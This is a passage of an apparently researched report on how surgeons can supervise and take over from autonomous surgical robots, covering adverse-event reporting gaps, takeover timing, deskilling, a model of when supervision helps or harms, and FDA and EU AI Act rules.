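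Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled, even after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and year of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 903 devices. Makers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link was much less certain after adjustment for other differences between the devices.

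Ren and colleagues found that makers recalled 12% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2% of software-only devices. Surgical robots combine both. However, about three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, and a fault in a scanner may have little in common with a fault in a robot arm.

Recalls were also more likely for devices with reported "usage" problems, meaning people had not used the device as its maker expected. Such labels need some caution, because makers file most of the reports and have a reason to blame the user. For example, Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents where its heart monitors allegedly missed abnormal rhythms. If a surgeon fails to stop a robot in time, its maker could also describe the injury as a usage problem.

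### Who had control, and which software

Someone investigating an injury by an autonomous robot would first want to know whether the robot or the surgeon was in control. MAUDE has a field for the operator of the device, but its codes are nearly all for people, such as physician, nurse or patient. The closest code for an autonomous robot is "device unattended", which doesn't fit a robot that a surgeon is watching. A report on a robot that autonomously milled through a tendon would therefore probably list a physician as the operator, as would a report on a surgeon who cut the tendon by hand.

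MAUDE has no field for the software version. A maker could retrain a robot's learned policy several times without changing the model number. If injuries rose after one update, analysts could find the connection only if the people filing reports had mentioned the version.

Some failures of a learned policy may not count as malfunctions. If a robot misidentifies an unusual duct, for example, it might still be working as its engineers built it. StarFish Medical, which develops devices for other firms, points out that an AI system can make worse predictions without anything breaking, such as when patients differ from those in the training data.

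The most serious omission from adverse-event reports is cases in which the surgeon intervened successfully. If a surgeon stops a robot just before it clips the wrong duct, nobody is hurt, so the hospital has no duty to report it. The manufacturer must report dangerous malfunctions, but it may not learn of the incident or may not consider it a malfunction.

This makes MAUDE a poor guide to whether surgeons should keep supervising robots. Suppose surgeons override a robot 100 times in 10,000 operations. Sixty of the overrides prevent an injury, 35 make no difference and five cause an injury. In another five operations, the robot injures the patient and the surgeon doesn't stop it. Even with perfect reporting of injuries, MAUDE would contain five caused by the robot and five caused by overrides. Supervision would seem to do as much harm as the robot, even though it had prevented 60 injuries.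 Overrides could just as well cause more injuries than they prevent, and MAUDE wouldn't show that either.

### What a useful log would record

Robots could record most of the missing information automatically, much as flight recorders do in aircraft. A log used to judge both the robot and its supervisor would need at least the following.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
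| Every operation, including those without problems | How often failures happen |
| Software version, settings and active features | Whether an update made the robot safer or more dangerous |
| The time of every handoff, alert and override | Who had control, and how long the surgeon had to react |
| Camera images, instrument positions and forces | What the surgeon and robot could have detected |
| The structures the robot identified and its next planned movement | What the robot was about to do when the surgeon stopped it |
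| The surgeon's reason for each override | Whether the surgeon saw a danger, disagreed with the plan or wanted to save time |
| The patient's condition weeks and months later | Whether an operation that seemed successful caused harm |

A record of the robot's planned movement would help reviewers judge whether an override was necessary, because it shows what the robot was about to do. The policy that Yee and colleagues tested in rabbits generated 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, and the gallbladder robot SRT-H describes its next step in words. A log could store both, and expert surgeons who didn't know how the patient fared could then review the recording. They would still have to guess about anything beyond the next few seconds, because the tissue would have changed as the robot moved.

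Surgeons may not give an honest reason for an override if they expect a lawyer to read it. One compromise would keep the surgeon's comments confidential but let injured patients obtain the video, the handoff times and the robot's planned movements.

Several researchers have proposed parts of such a system. Alemzadeh and colleagues call for better accident investigation and for robots that monitor the surgeon, the patient and the device throughout an operation. Rowe and Rowe would link adverse-event reports to the number of operations and to Australia's joint replacement registry, which could provide rates and long-term results. Ren and colleagues, who had to combine MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries, want a unified surveillance system. Keenan and colleagues call for registries of adverse events in robotic surgery. StarFish Medical would add fields to MAUDE for problems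 specific to AI, such as whether similar inputs produce similar outputs.

Of these proposals, the monitoring system comes closest to recording whether the surgeon or the robot had control. The registries would be valuable for measuring patient outcomes, but a registry that recorded only "robotic surgery" would not distinguish teleoperated operations from autonomous ones.

The FDA's own reform mainly improves access to reports. In March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time, and scheduled it to replace MAUDE in May. The change also removes some of the codes that makers use to classify events, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), so analysts will need care when comparing reports from before and after it. Faster publication could help hospitals notice a bad software update sooner, but only if the reports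 identify the version. The FDA could add fields for the software version and for who had control at little cost, long before every robot carries a full recorder.

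## Can a supervising surgeon notice a failure and take over in time?

Adverse-event reports leave out the operations in which a surgeon stopped a robot just in time, so they can't show how well supervision works. Experiments give little reason to expect a surgeon to stop a robot in the last second or two before a cut. A surgeon is much more likely to intervene in time if the robot pauses before it does anything irreversible.

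### Five steps in a few seconds

Suppose a robot with a learned policy is removing a gallbladder and moves its clip applier towards the main bile duct. To prevent the injury, the surgeon has to complete five steps before the clip closes.

| Step | What the surgeon has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | See that the clip applier is heading for the wrong structure | The surgeon is looking elsewhere, or the picture seems normal |
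| Understand | Work out which duct it is and what the robot has already clipped or cut | The surgeon assumes that the robot has identified the duct correctly |
| Decide | Choose whether to wait, stop the robot or take over | Waiting uses up time, and stopping a sound operation has its own risks |
| Regain the instruments | Get both hands on the controls and match them to the robot's arms | An arm is at the limit of its movement, or the wrong instrument is attached |
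| Act | Make the safe movement | The surgeon is out of practice, or it is too late |

A supervising surgeon may have very little time to notice a failure and take over. In Yee and colleagues' experiments on rabbits, the robot had the cutting current on for only three to five seconds.

Surgeons can have difficulty detecting a problem from a console. According to the review *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, they can become so immersed in the console that they lose track of the patient, the robot's arms and the rest of the team, and the arms often collide as a result. Bedside staff could compensate by speaking up, but they sometimes disengage because the robot leaves them with less to do. The surgeons in these operations were moving the instruments themselves. A surgeon who only watches would have less to do, and might disengage for the same reason as the bedside staff.

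Deciding when to take over is hard because a robot corrects most of its own errors. The gallbladder robot SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, so a surgeon who stopped it at every odd movement would interrupt it repeatedly. Doctors may also have to defend an override afterwards. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. A doctor who overrules the tool has to do extra paperwork and justify the decision, and the patient could be harmed if the tool was right.

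A surgeon who rightly decides to take over still has to get control of the instruments. One operation on a rabbit failed at the handoff because an arm's joints were in an awkward position, and a similar fault could block a transfer back to the surgeon. The surgeon may also need a different instrument. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* explains that an assistant has to remove the old instrument from the robot's arm before inserting the new one. A rescue can therefore depend on how quickly the assistant reacts.

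A robot that is holding a bleeding vessel shut can't safely let go or freeze. Handing control to the surgeon is also risky, because the jaws may open if the surgeon's fingers are apart at that moment. The robot has to keep holding the vessel and adjust its grip as the tissue moves, so it must keep working competently during the emergency that triggered its request for help.

### How fast people take over

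Most experiments on robots that assist surgeons don't test whether the surgeon can notice a failure and take over. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies, and in about 70% of them the robot steered the camera. Nearly two-thirds of the studies used phantoms, and the rest used simulations or tissue outside the body. Researchers mainly measured workload, speed and ease of use, which generally improved. But a surgeon with a lighter workload may still be slow to notice that the robot is failing.

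*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) used a surgeon's console to study emergency takeovers in simulated driving. Fifteen volunteers sat at a da Vinci console with a steering wheel attached to its hand controls. The simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while each volunteer looked away and typed a text message. An alarm then sounded, three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped into the road in two of the four scenarios and stayed on the pavement in the other two, making the alarm false.

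The drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to start using the controls in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds in runs with one. When the pedestrian was in the road, that left them 0.2 or 0.3 seconds to avoid an accident. But slower drivers were not noticeably more likely to crash.

Understanding the scene seemed to matter more than taking over quickly. After each run, the volunteers answered questions about the scene, such as what had caused the emergency and whether another car was coming. Those who answered better crashed significantly less often in the last two scenarios, though the link across all four could be due to chance. With practice, the volunteers understood the scene slightly better but took over no faster. In the false-alarm scenarios, 27% and 40% of them did not realise that the automated system had caused the emergency.

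Some of the danger came from the takeover itself. Most collisions were with the kerb, and there were more collisions in the second scenario than in the first. In the second scenario, a car was coming the other way but the alarm was false, so nobody would have been at risk if the automated car had carried on.

A supervising surgeon would have some advantages over these drivers, who weren't watching the road and had practised for only a minute. But a surgical error can be harder to spot than a pedestrian, because two ducts can look alike even to a surgeon who has watched the whole operation. Levendovics and colleagues also found no link between driving experience and how well people took over. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a link, but hospitals shouldn't assume that a skilled surgeon will be good at taking over from a robot.

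Takeover times also vary greatly between people. Levendovics and colleagues cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers who face no immediate hazard. If surgeons vary as much, a warning period long enough for the average surgeon would be too short for many others. Pilots are a less useful comparison for takeovers that must happen within seconds, because an airliner's crew at cruising altitude usually has longer to work out what is wrong than a surgeon has before a clip closes.

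### Too much trust and too little

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Levendovics and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor poorly during long periods of inactivity and tend to trust automation too much. If a robot injured one bile duct in every thousand operations, as in an earlier example, a surgeon who supervised 200 operations a year would see such an error about once every five years.

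The same problem seems to occur in medicine. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which people working with AI took 41% longer to identify errors than people relying on their own judgement. It also reports a July 2026 study in which doctors tended to keep trusting an AI system after seeing results that contradicted it.

Experience can make people slower to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot as it moved around a map and intervened when they thought it was failing. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Waiting makes sense when a robot is stuck against a wall, because nothing gets worse, but a surgeon who has learned to wait because SRT-H often corrects itself might wait too long when the robot is about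 to clip the wrong duct.

Doctors can also trust an accurate machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure, the AI model was more accurate than 78% of them, but using it didn't improve their accuracy on average because they gave its answers too little weight. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found that people distrusted and overrode algorithms, even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate. This tendency was strongest among highly trained experts.

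A surgeon's attention might drift during a routine dissection, causing them to miss a real error. An hour later, the same surgeon might stop the robot unnecessarily because it approaches an artery from an unfamiliar side.

### Losing the skill to take over

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after it became routine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the drop and thought over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg,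 2025).

Procedures in the Polish study were not randomly assigned, and each period lasted only three months, so a change of season or a different mix of patients could explain the drop. The study also involved only one AI system and only experienced doctors.

A later Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger.

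| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the less experienced doctors' patients. But the study can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp.

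Both studies could be right, because they measured doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Surgeons who supervise robots would be in the Polish doctors' position, because the robot would do most of their operations and they would work unaided only when it failed.

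Surgeons may also lose more skill than the doctors in both studies, who still handled the colonoscope themselves and used the AI only to help them look. A surgeon who watches an autonomous robot gets no practice with the instruments.

### Whether people improve on a better machine

People working with AI tend to do worse than the better of the two would alone. The gap averaged 0.23 standard deviations, a small difference, across the 106 experiments analyzed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

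The review uses two tasks from the same set of experiments to illustrate the split.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. If that is true of surgery, surgeons will become worse at choosing when to override robots as the robots become better at surgery than they are.

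Later work mostly supports the overall finding. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the review with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the original. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples. Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 healthcare studies and found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*.

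*Confirmation bias* (2025), however, points out that the original review found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases in which groups combining people and AI models diagnosed better than people or AI models alone, because the two made different mistakes. A group can pool its answers before anyone acts on a diagnosis. A surgical team could do the same before a robot starts to cut, but would have little chance to do so during the cut.

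These results don't apply directly to a supervised robot. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. An autonomous robot acts unless the surgeon stops it, so if the surgeon seldom intervenes, outcomes should stay close to what the robot would achieve alone. The experiments also measured average performance, often on tasks where a mistake did little harm. Supervision in surgery is meant to prevent rare disasters, so it is better to count the injuries that surgeons prevent and those they cause.

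### When supervision causes more injuries than it prevents

In this invented example, a robot performs 1,000 operations and would injure the patient in 10 of them. The supervising surgeon prevents six of those injuries but also interrupts 2% of the operations that were going well, and a fifth of those interruptions injure the patient. Engineers then improve the robot so that it would injure the patient in only three operations, while the surgeon behaves as before.

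| Per 1,000 operations | Original robot | Improved robot |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries without a supervisor | 10 | 3 |
| Injuries the surgeon prevents | 6 | 1.8 |
| Sound operations the surgeon interrupts | about 20 | about 20 |
| Injuries from those interruptions | about 4 | about 4 |
| Injuries with a supervisor | about 8 | about 5 |

On balance, supervising the original robot prevents two injuries, while supervising the improved one causes about two. Even if the surgeon caught all three of the improved robot's errors, supervision would cause one more injury than it prevented.

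In general, let *e* be the share of operations in which the robot errs, *r* the share of those errors that the surgeon rescues, *i* the share of sound operations that the surgeon interrupts, and *h* the share of those interruptions that cause an injury. Supervision reduces injuries if

*e* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *i* × *h*

With the numbers above, the benefit and harm of supervision are equal when the robot errs in about 6.6 operations per thousand. If the surgeon interrupted half as many sound operations, supervision would be worthwhile at error rates down to about 3.3 per thousand.

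The surgeon's own injury rate doesn't appear in the formula. Supervision can therefore make a robot safer even when the robot operates better than the surgeon, provided that the surgeon catches some of its errors and does little damage when interrupting needlessly. The surgeon's skill still matters indirectly, because it affects how many errors they recognise and how well they operate after taking over.

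The share of interruptions that injure a patient is probably the easiest of these numbers to change. A rate of one in five is plausible only if the surgeon seizes the instruments mid-movement and finishes by hand. A surgeon who pauses the robot, looks again and lets it continue should injure far fewer patients. If one interruption in a hundred caused an injury, supervising the improved robot would prevent 1.8 injuries per thousand operations and cause 0.2.

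The example also treats all injuries as equally serious. If the robot's errors cut bile ducts and the surgeon's interruptions cause only minor bleeding, patients may be better off with supervision even if it leads to more injuries overall.

The surgeon's behaviour would probably change as the robot improved. With fewer errors to find, the surgeon might pay less attention and miss a larger share of them, which would strengthen the case against supervision. But the surgeon might also trust the robot more and interrupt it needlessly less often. Engineers could measure both effects in a simulator by planting errors in some operations and leaving others alone.

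### Ways to organise supervision

Hospitals and makers can improve these numbers through the way they set up supervision.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | The surgeon decides without time pressure | The surgeon may start to approve out of habit |
| Alarm when the model is uncertain | The surgeon doesn't have to spot every problem alone | It misses confident mistakes and raises false alarms |
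| Automatic safe state | The surgeon has time to understand the problem | Some steps have no simple safe state |
| Limits on force and area | They work without anyone reacting | The wrong duct may be inside the permitted area |
| One remote supervisor for several robots | Each surgeon can cover more patients | Two robots may need help at once |
| Required manual practice | The surgeon keeps the skill to take over | Practice on patients may give them a worse operation |

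Requiring the surgeon's approval before the robot clips is the best protection against clipping the wrong duct. The robot would stop with the clip applier open, mark the structure it had identified and wait. If the surgeon wrongly refused, the patient would spend a few more minutes under anaesthetic but wouldn't be injured. Liu and colleagues' review found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. That is a reason to have the surgeon identify the duct too, instead of just accepting the robot's identification.

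Having the surgeon check every movement would be slow. Planning and supervision already took up about 30% of the robot STAR's time when it sewed bowel in pigs. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions, such as clipping and cutting, would be more practical. But approval achieves little when the surgeon can't tell whether a plan is good, as when a kidney tumour is hidden beneath the surface.

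An alarm can help if the robot can detect when it is likely to fail. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a robot that pulls soft tissue into a chosen shape. Five neural networks each compute the next movement, and the robot follows their average. In successful attempts, the spread between their outputs usually drops sharply after the first movement. If it doesn't, the robot stops and a person finishes the task by teleoperation.

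In 40 trials on chicken and beef, the robot would have failed 21 times by itself. With an alarm based on disagreement about position, only two trials failed, but a person took over in 23, four of them because of false alarms. Adding disagreement about rotation cut the missed failures from two to one but raised the false alarms from four to nine. In a further test with two arms, the position alarm went off in seven of ten trials, though only one needed help.

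This is good evidence that a robot can detect some of its own failures early, when a takeover is easy. It provides little evidence about emergencies, because a failure here meant only that the tissue ended up in the wrong shape. The five networks also learned from the same data, so in surgery they might all choose the same wrong duct, and no alarm would sound. Wang and colleagues suggest a robot could show the surgeon its reasoning when its confidence is low. That might help the surgeon understand the problem sooner, but they say it is still hard to get such models to respond in under a second.

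Safe states and physical limits depend less on the surgeon's reactions. If engineers can't define a safe state for a step, the surgeon should have both hands on the controls during it. Limits on force and on the area where the robot can operate can stop it from driving an instrument into the liver, but not from clipping the main bile duct, because any area large enough for the operation is likely to include that duct.

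Having each surgeon supervise several robots remotely would save the most surgeons' time, but it would make problems much harder to understand. A surgeon who switches to an unfamiliar patient when an alarm sounds is much like the drivers who looked up from their phones. Calls for help would also overlap. If each of four robots needed a surgeon 5% of the time, independently of the others, then whenever one needed help, there would be a 14% chance that at least one other did too. With ten robots, the chance would be 37%. False alarms would make this worse, and Thompson and colleagues' cost formula includes the risk that a needless call distracts the surgeon from another patient or robot. Someone at the bedside would still have to be able to open the patient's abdomen if the robot broke down.

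Some systems try to keep the surgeon's attention on the operation. In *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested a robot that drills into the spine. A headset measures how much of the time the surgeon looks at the vertebra, the drill or the drilling path. The robot drills by itself when attention is high, and the surgeon has to do more of the work as attention falls. In user studies, this was safer and more comfortable than either full robot control or full human control. But a surgeon can look at the right place and still misread it. Reducing the robot's help is also much safer with a drill that can pause than with an instrument holding a vessel shut.

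Regular practice without AI addresses the loss of skill, and experts called for it in response to the Polish colonoscopy study, according to The Decoder. For surgeons, ordinary operating practice is probably not enough, because taking over halfway through someone else's operation is a separate skill. They could rehearse it on simulators with planted failures, without risk to patients. In the driving experiment, practice improved volunteers' understanding of the scene but not their reaction time, so training should focus on working out what has gone wrong.

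Hospitals could also have the surgeon do part of the operation instead of watching all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, although it can't show that the division caused them. In one simulated surgical task that Colan and colleagues describe, human-AI teams succeeded every time, and they had fewer collisions when the person held the tissue and the AI controlled the cutting instrument. A surgeon holding the tissue is likely to be watching the cut and already has their hands on the controls, but can't supervise a second robot at the same time.

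## What regulators require before a robot may act on its own

Researchers can measure how quickly surgeons take over from a robot and how often they interrupt it needlessly. Neither the US routes to market nor the EU's AI Act sets a minimum standard for either measure. Regulators mostly assess the machine and leave manufacturers and hospitals to work out what the supervising surgeon should do.

### Three routes to the US market

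The FDA puts each device in Class I, II or III, from lowest risk to highest. A maker of a new surgical device then takes one of three main routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, the predicate, is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate | Da Vinci, TSolution One |
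| De Novo classification | No predicate exists, and the risk is low to moderate | The device's risks can be controlled well enough for Class I or II | AquaBeam |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | The device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials | An AI scanner that looks for cancer left behind in breast surgery, under review when Guzman and colleagues wrote |

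The FDA's discussion paper *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) describes the two-part 510(k) test. First, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Second, it must have the same technological characteristics, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and be as safe and effective as the predicate.

Makers can often get a surgical robot cleared without a trial in patients. The FDA treated early console robots as surgical tools, so a maker could show that the robot grasped, cut and sealed tissue in a few representative procedures and get clearance for a whole specialty, such as urology. This is reasonable when the surgeon makes every decision, because a tool that cuts well in one operation will probably cut well in the next. But it is a poor way to assess a learned policy, which might identify bile ducts reliably and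 still mistake a ureter for a blood vessel.

So far the FDA has put all surgical robots in Class II. Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at autonomy levels 4 and 5 would go into Class III and need premarket approval. Premarket approval would produce better evidence, but it costs more and takes longer, which could shut out small companies and leave specialties with small markets further behind.

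The first autonomous robot to get through De Novo classification would matter more than later ones because it could serve as a predicate for competitors' 510(k) submissions. If the FDA accepted weak evidence from the first maker, it would find it hard to ask the others for stronger evidence.

### How small changes add up

A 510(k) predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older predicate, in a chain going back decades. Small differences can add up until the newest device has little in common with the oldest, a process called *predicate creep*. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from laboratory testing. To clear a test that identifies where a tumour came from, the FDA compared it with software for diagnosing autoimmune disease, which it had cleared by comparison with a test for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to match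 samples against a database.

The FDA judged the first surgical robots equivalent to devices that hold a laparoscope, the camera used in keyhole surgery, and classified them as "endoscope and accessories". One early predicate (an existing device used for comparison) was AESOP, a 1993 robotic arm that held the camera and moved it when the surgeon spoke or pressed a pedal. The FDA put da Vinci in the same category, although it cuts and sews.

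In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) traced the earlier devices behind the 510(k) clearance of the da Vinci Si, a 2009 model. They found 50 devices under 15 product codes, which the FDA uses to group devices with the same use and technology. These included freezing probes, ultrasonic cutters, a surgical sponge and a camera positioner that the FDA had classified with operating tables. Most of the large increases in complexity came from combining several familiar devices in one new machine.

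Lefkovich and Rothenberg don't claim that this made da Vinci dangerous. They note that some creep is necessary for devices to improve, that a new product code may reflect an administrative decision, and that the FDA has changed how it reviews surgical robots since 2014. But they also cite an earlier study of the ancestry of surgical robots, in which only 7% of clearances came with clinical data. They suggest that the FDA map this ancestry and ask for extra evidence, such as a small clinical trial, when a device differs greatly from its predecessors.

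Autonomy could increase gradually in the same way. Suppose the FDA clears a console robot that also steers its own camera. The second model holds tissue taut on command, the third places a clip where the surgeon has marked the duct, and the fourth finds the duct and proposes where to clip. Although each model resembles its predecessor, the fourth introduces the risk that the robot will choose the wrong duct.

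The FDA could break this chain at any point by deciding that a change raises different questions of safety. The sensible place to do so is the third model, which is the first to do something irreversible by itself. However, the 510(k) test doesn't mention autonomy, so the outcome would depend on how reviewers interpret "different questions". A rule requiring new clinical evidence for any increase in autonomy over an irreversible step would be simple to write, and makers would know about it in advance.

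### "Not actually a robot"

The FDA's vocabulary makes such changes harder to see. Its public page, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, describes da Vinci and its competitors as robotically-assisted surgical devices and says that such a device "is not actually a robot", since it can't operate without direct human control.

The 2015 discussion paper's statement that no robot on the market works autonomously covers only the devices it defines, which are tools for operating through small incisions. It therefore doesn't conflict with the FDA's clearance of robots that mill bone by themselves. Those robots belong to another category, "stereotaxic instrument", which the FDA created for rigid frames that guide probes into the brain. Innolitics' *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System*, a copy of the FDA's classification data, defines the bone-milling robots as carrying out planned surgical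 movements "under user supervision".

US regulation already recognises two relationships between surgeon and machine, direct control and supervision, but its definition of supervision doesn't specify what the supervisor has to do. This has caused few problems for bone mills, because the surgeon has a fixed path to check and a button to press. A robot with a learned policy could meet the same definition while giving the surgeon far less information to judge it by.

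### Software that changes after clearance

A maker that wants to retrain a learned policy would normally have to go back to the FDA if the change could affect safety. The FDA now lets makers of AI devices get some changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Guzman and colleagues list the plan's three parts, which might look like this for a robot that removes gallbladders.

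- **Description of modifications.** The maker may retrain the policy on new recordings, but may not add tasks or remove the step at which the surgeon approves a clip.
- **Modification protocol.** Each new version must pass a fixed set of tests, with pass marks that the maker set beforehand.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks, such as a version that handles inflamed gallbladders better but ordinary ones worse.

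In Yee and colleagues' simulator tests, versions of the robot's control policy that better predicted a surgeon's recorded movements were less safe. A maker that tested updates only on old recordings could therefore satisfy its plan and still release a more dangerous robot. The test protocol should include runs in which the robot's own movements change what it sees next.

Performance can also fall without any update, because patients or working methods change. Guzman and colleagues write that current rules give little guidance on how to detect this. They also say it is unclear who must monitor performance and report injuries when one company builds the robot and another writes the software. A change control plan could settle that by naming one company for each duty.

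### Who licenses a decision-maker

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a device, and state medical boards decide who may practise medicine. A robot that makes operative decisions seems to fall under both or neither. Lee and colleagues describe a concern that robots at autonomy levels 4 and 5 would count as practising medicine, which the FDA does not usually regulate. They want medical societies, regulators and engineers to decide together how to evaluate these robots.

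The concern seems overstated for the robot itself. A machine that a company sells to treat patients is a device however many decisions it makes, and the FDA has already authorised an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. State medical boards license people, and they have no procedure for testing a robot and no engineers to test one.

No regulator checks whether a surgeon can supervise a particular robot. The FDA makes sure that manufacturers provide training programmes, but it doesn't accredit surgeons' training or oversee it once a device is on the market. A state licence covers medicine in general and doesn't require surgeons to show that they can take over from a particular robot. The hospital decides who may use its equipment, but it may have bought the robot to save on surgeons' time.

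Written limits on a robot's use may do little to control how it is used. The FDA has never authorised a robotically-assisted device specifically for treating cancer, and its evidence for the relevant clearances covers only 30 days after surgery. Surgeons use the robots on cancer patients anyway, and the FDA accepts that it generally doesn't regulate such choices. If it cleared an autonomous robot on condition that a surgeon watch throughout, some hospitals might not follow that condition either.

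The FDA has more power over the machine. AquaBeam stops cutting when the surgeon's foot leaves the pedal, so a surgeon using it as intended can't walk away while it cuts. A robot could likewise be designed not to clip the duct until a surgeon at the console has marked it. Federal law also lets the FDA restrict a device to users with particular training or experience if safe use depends on it, a power that would suit autonomous robots well.

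The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that January, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised the system and state law allowed it. A similar law for surgery could have the FDA judge how well the robot operates and let each state decide whether a surgeon must be present. States short of surgeons might well choose differently from the rest, which would at least produce evidence about both arrangements.

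The FDA is working on oversight through draft guidance for surgical robots in 2026 and a December workshop on devices with autonomous capabilities.

### Two European laws, one assessment

In the EU, a surgical robot that uses AI has to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation, which covers the whole robot, and the AI Act, which adds requirements for the AI inside it. *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), legally non-binding guidance from a group of member-state officials called the MDCG, explains that the device rules address software but not the risks specific to AI.

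Medical AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Surgical robots need that assessment. The high-risk label adds duties on training data, automatic logs and human oversight, but it doesn't move a robot into a higher class under the device rules.

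*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component in July. The new definition includes any part whose failure would endanger people's health. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would be dangerous. Automatic camera control could therefore count even if its maker describes it as a convenience, because a surgeon who loses the picture mid-cut could injure the patient. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the definition changed, so makers should check borderline cases against the new text.

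The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its assessment of the device, so the maker doesn't have to go through a separate procedure for them and can keep a single technical file.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where other product laws protect people equally well, so that it can limit the matching AI Act duties |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that already assess devices to apply for designation under the AI Act |
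| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements begin to apply to AI in medical devices, a year later than first planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were already on the market |

If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before August 2028, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. The 2030 deadline may apply to robots meant for public hospitals, depending on whether those hospitals count as public authorities. If retraining a learned policy counts as a significant change, makers may put off useful updates to avoid a new assessment. If it doesn't, a robot could behave quite differently from the 2028 version and still remain exempt.

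The oversight duty could be narrowed before it applies to surgery. The European Commission may limit it where device law protects patients equally well. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules, would also change the AI Act's list of product laws. The July amendments moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, an oversight duty would apply to surgical robots only if lawmakers wrote one into device law.

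### What Article 14 requires of a supervisor

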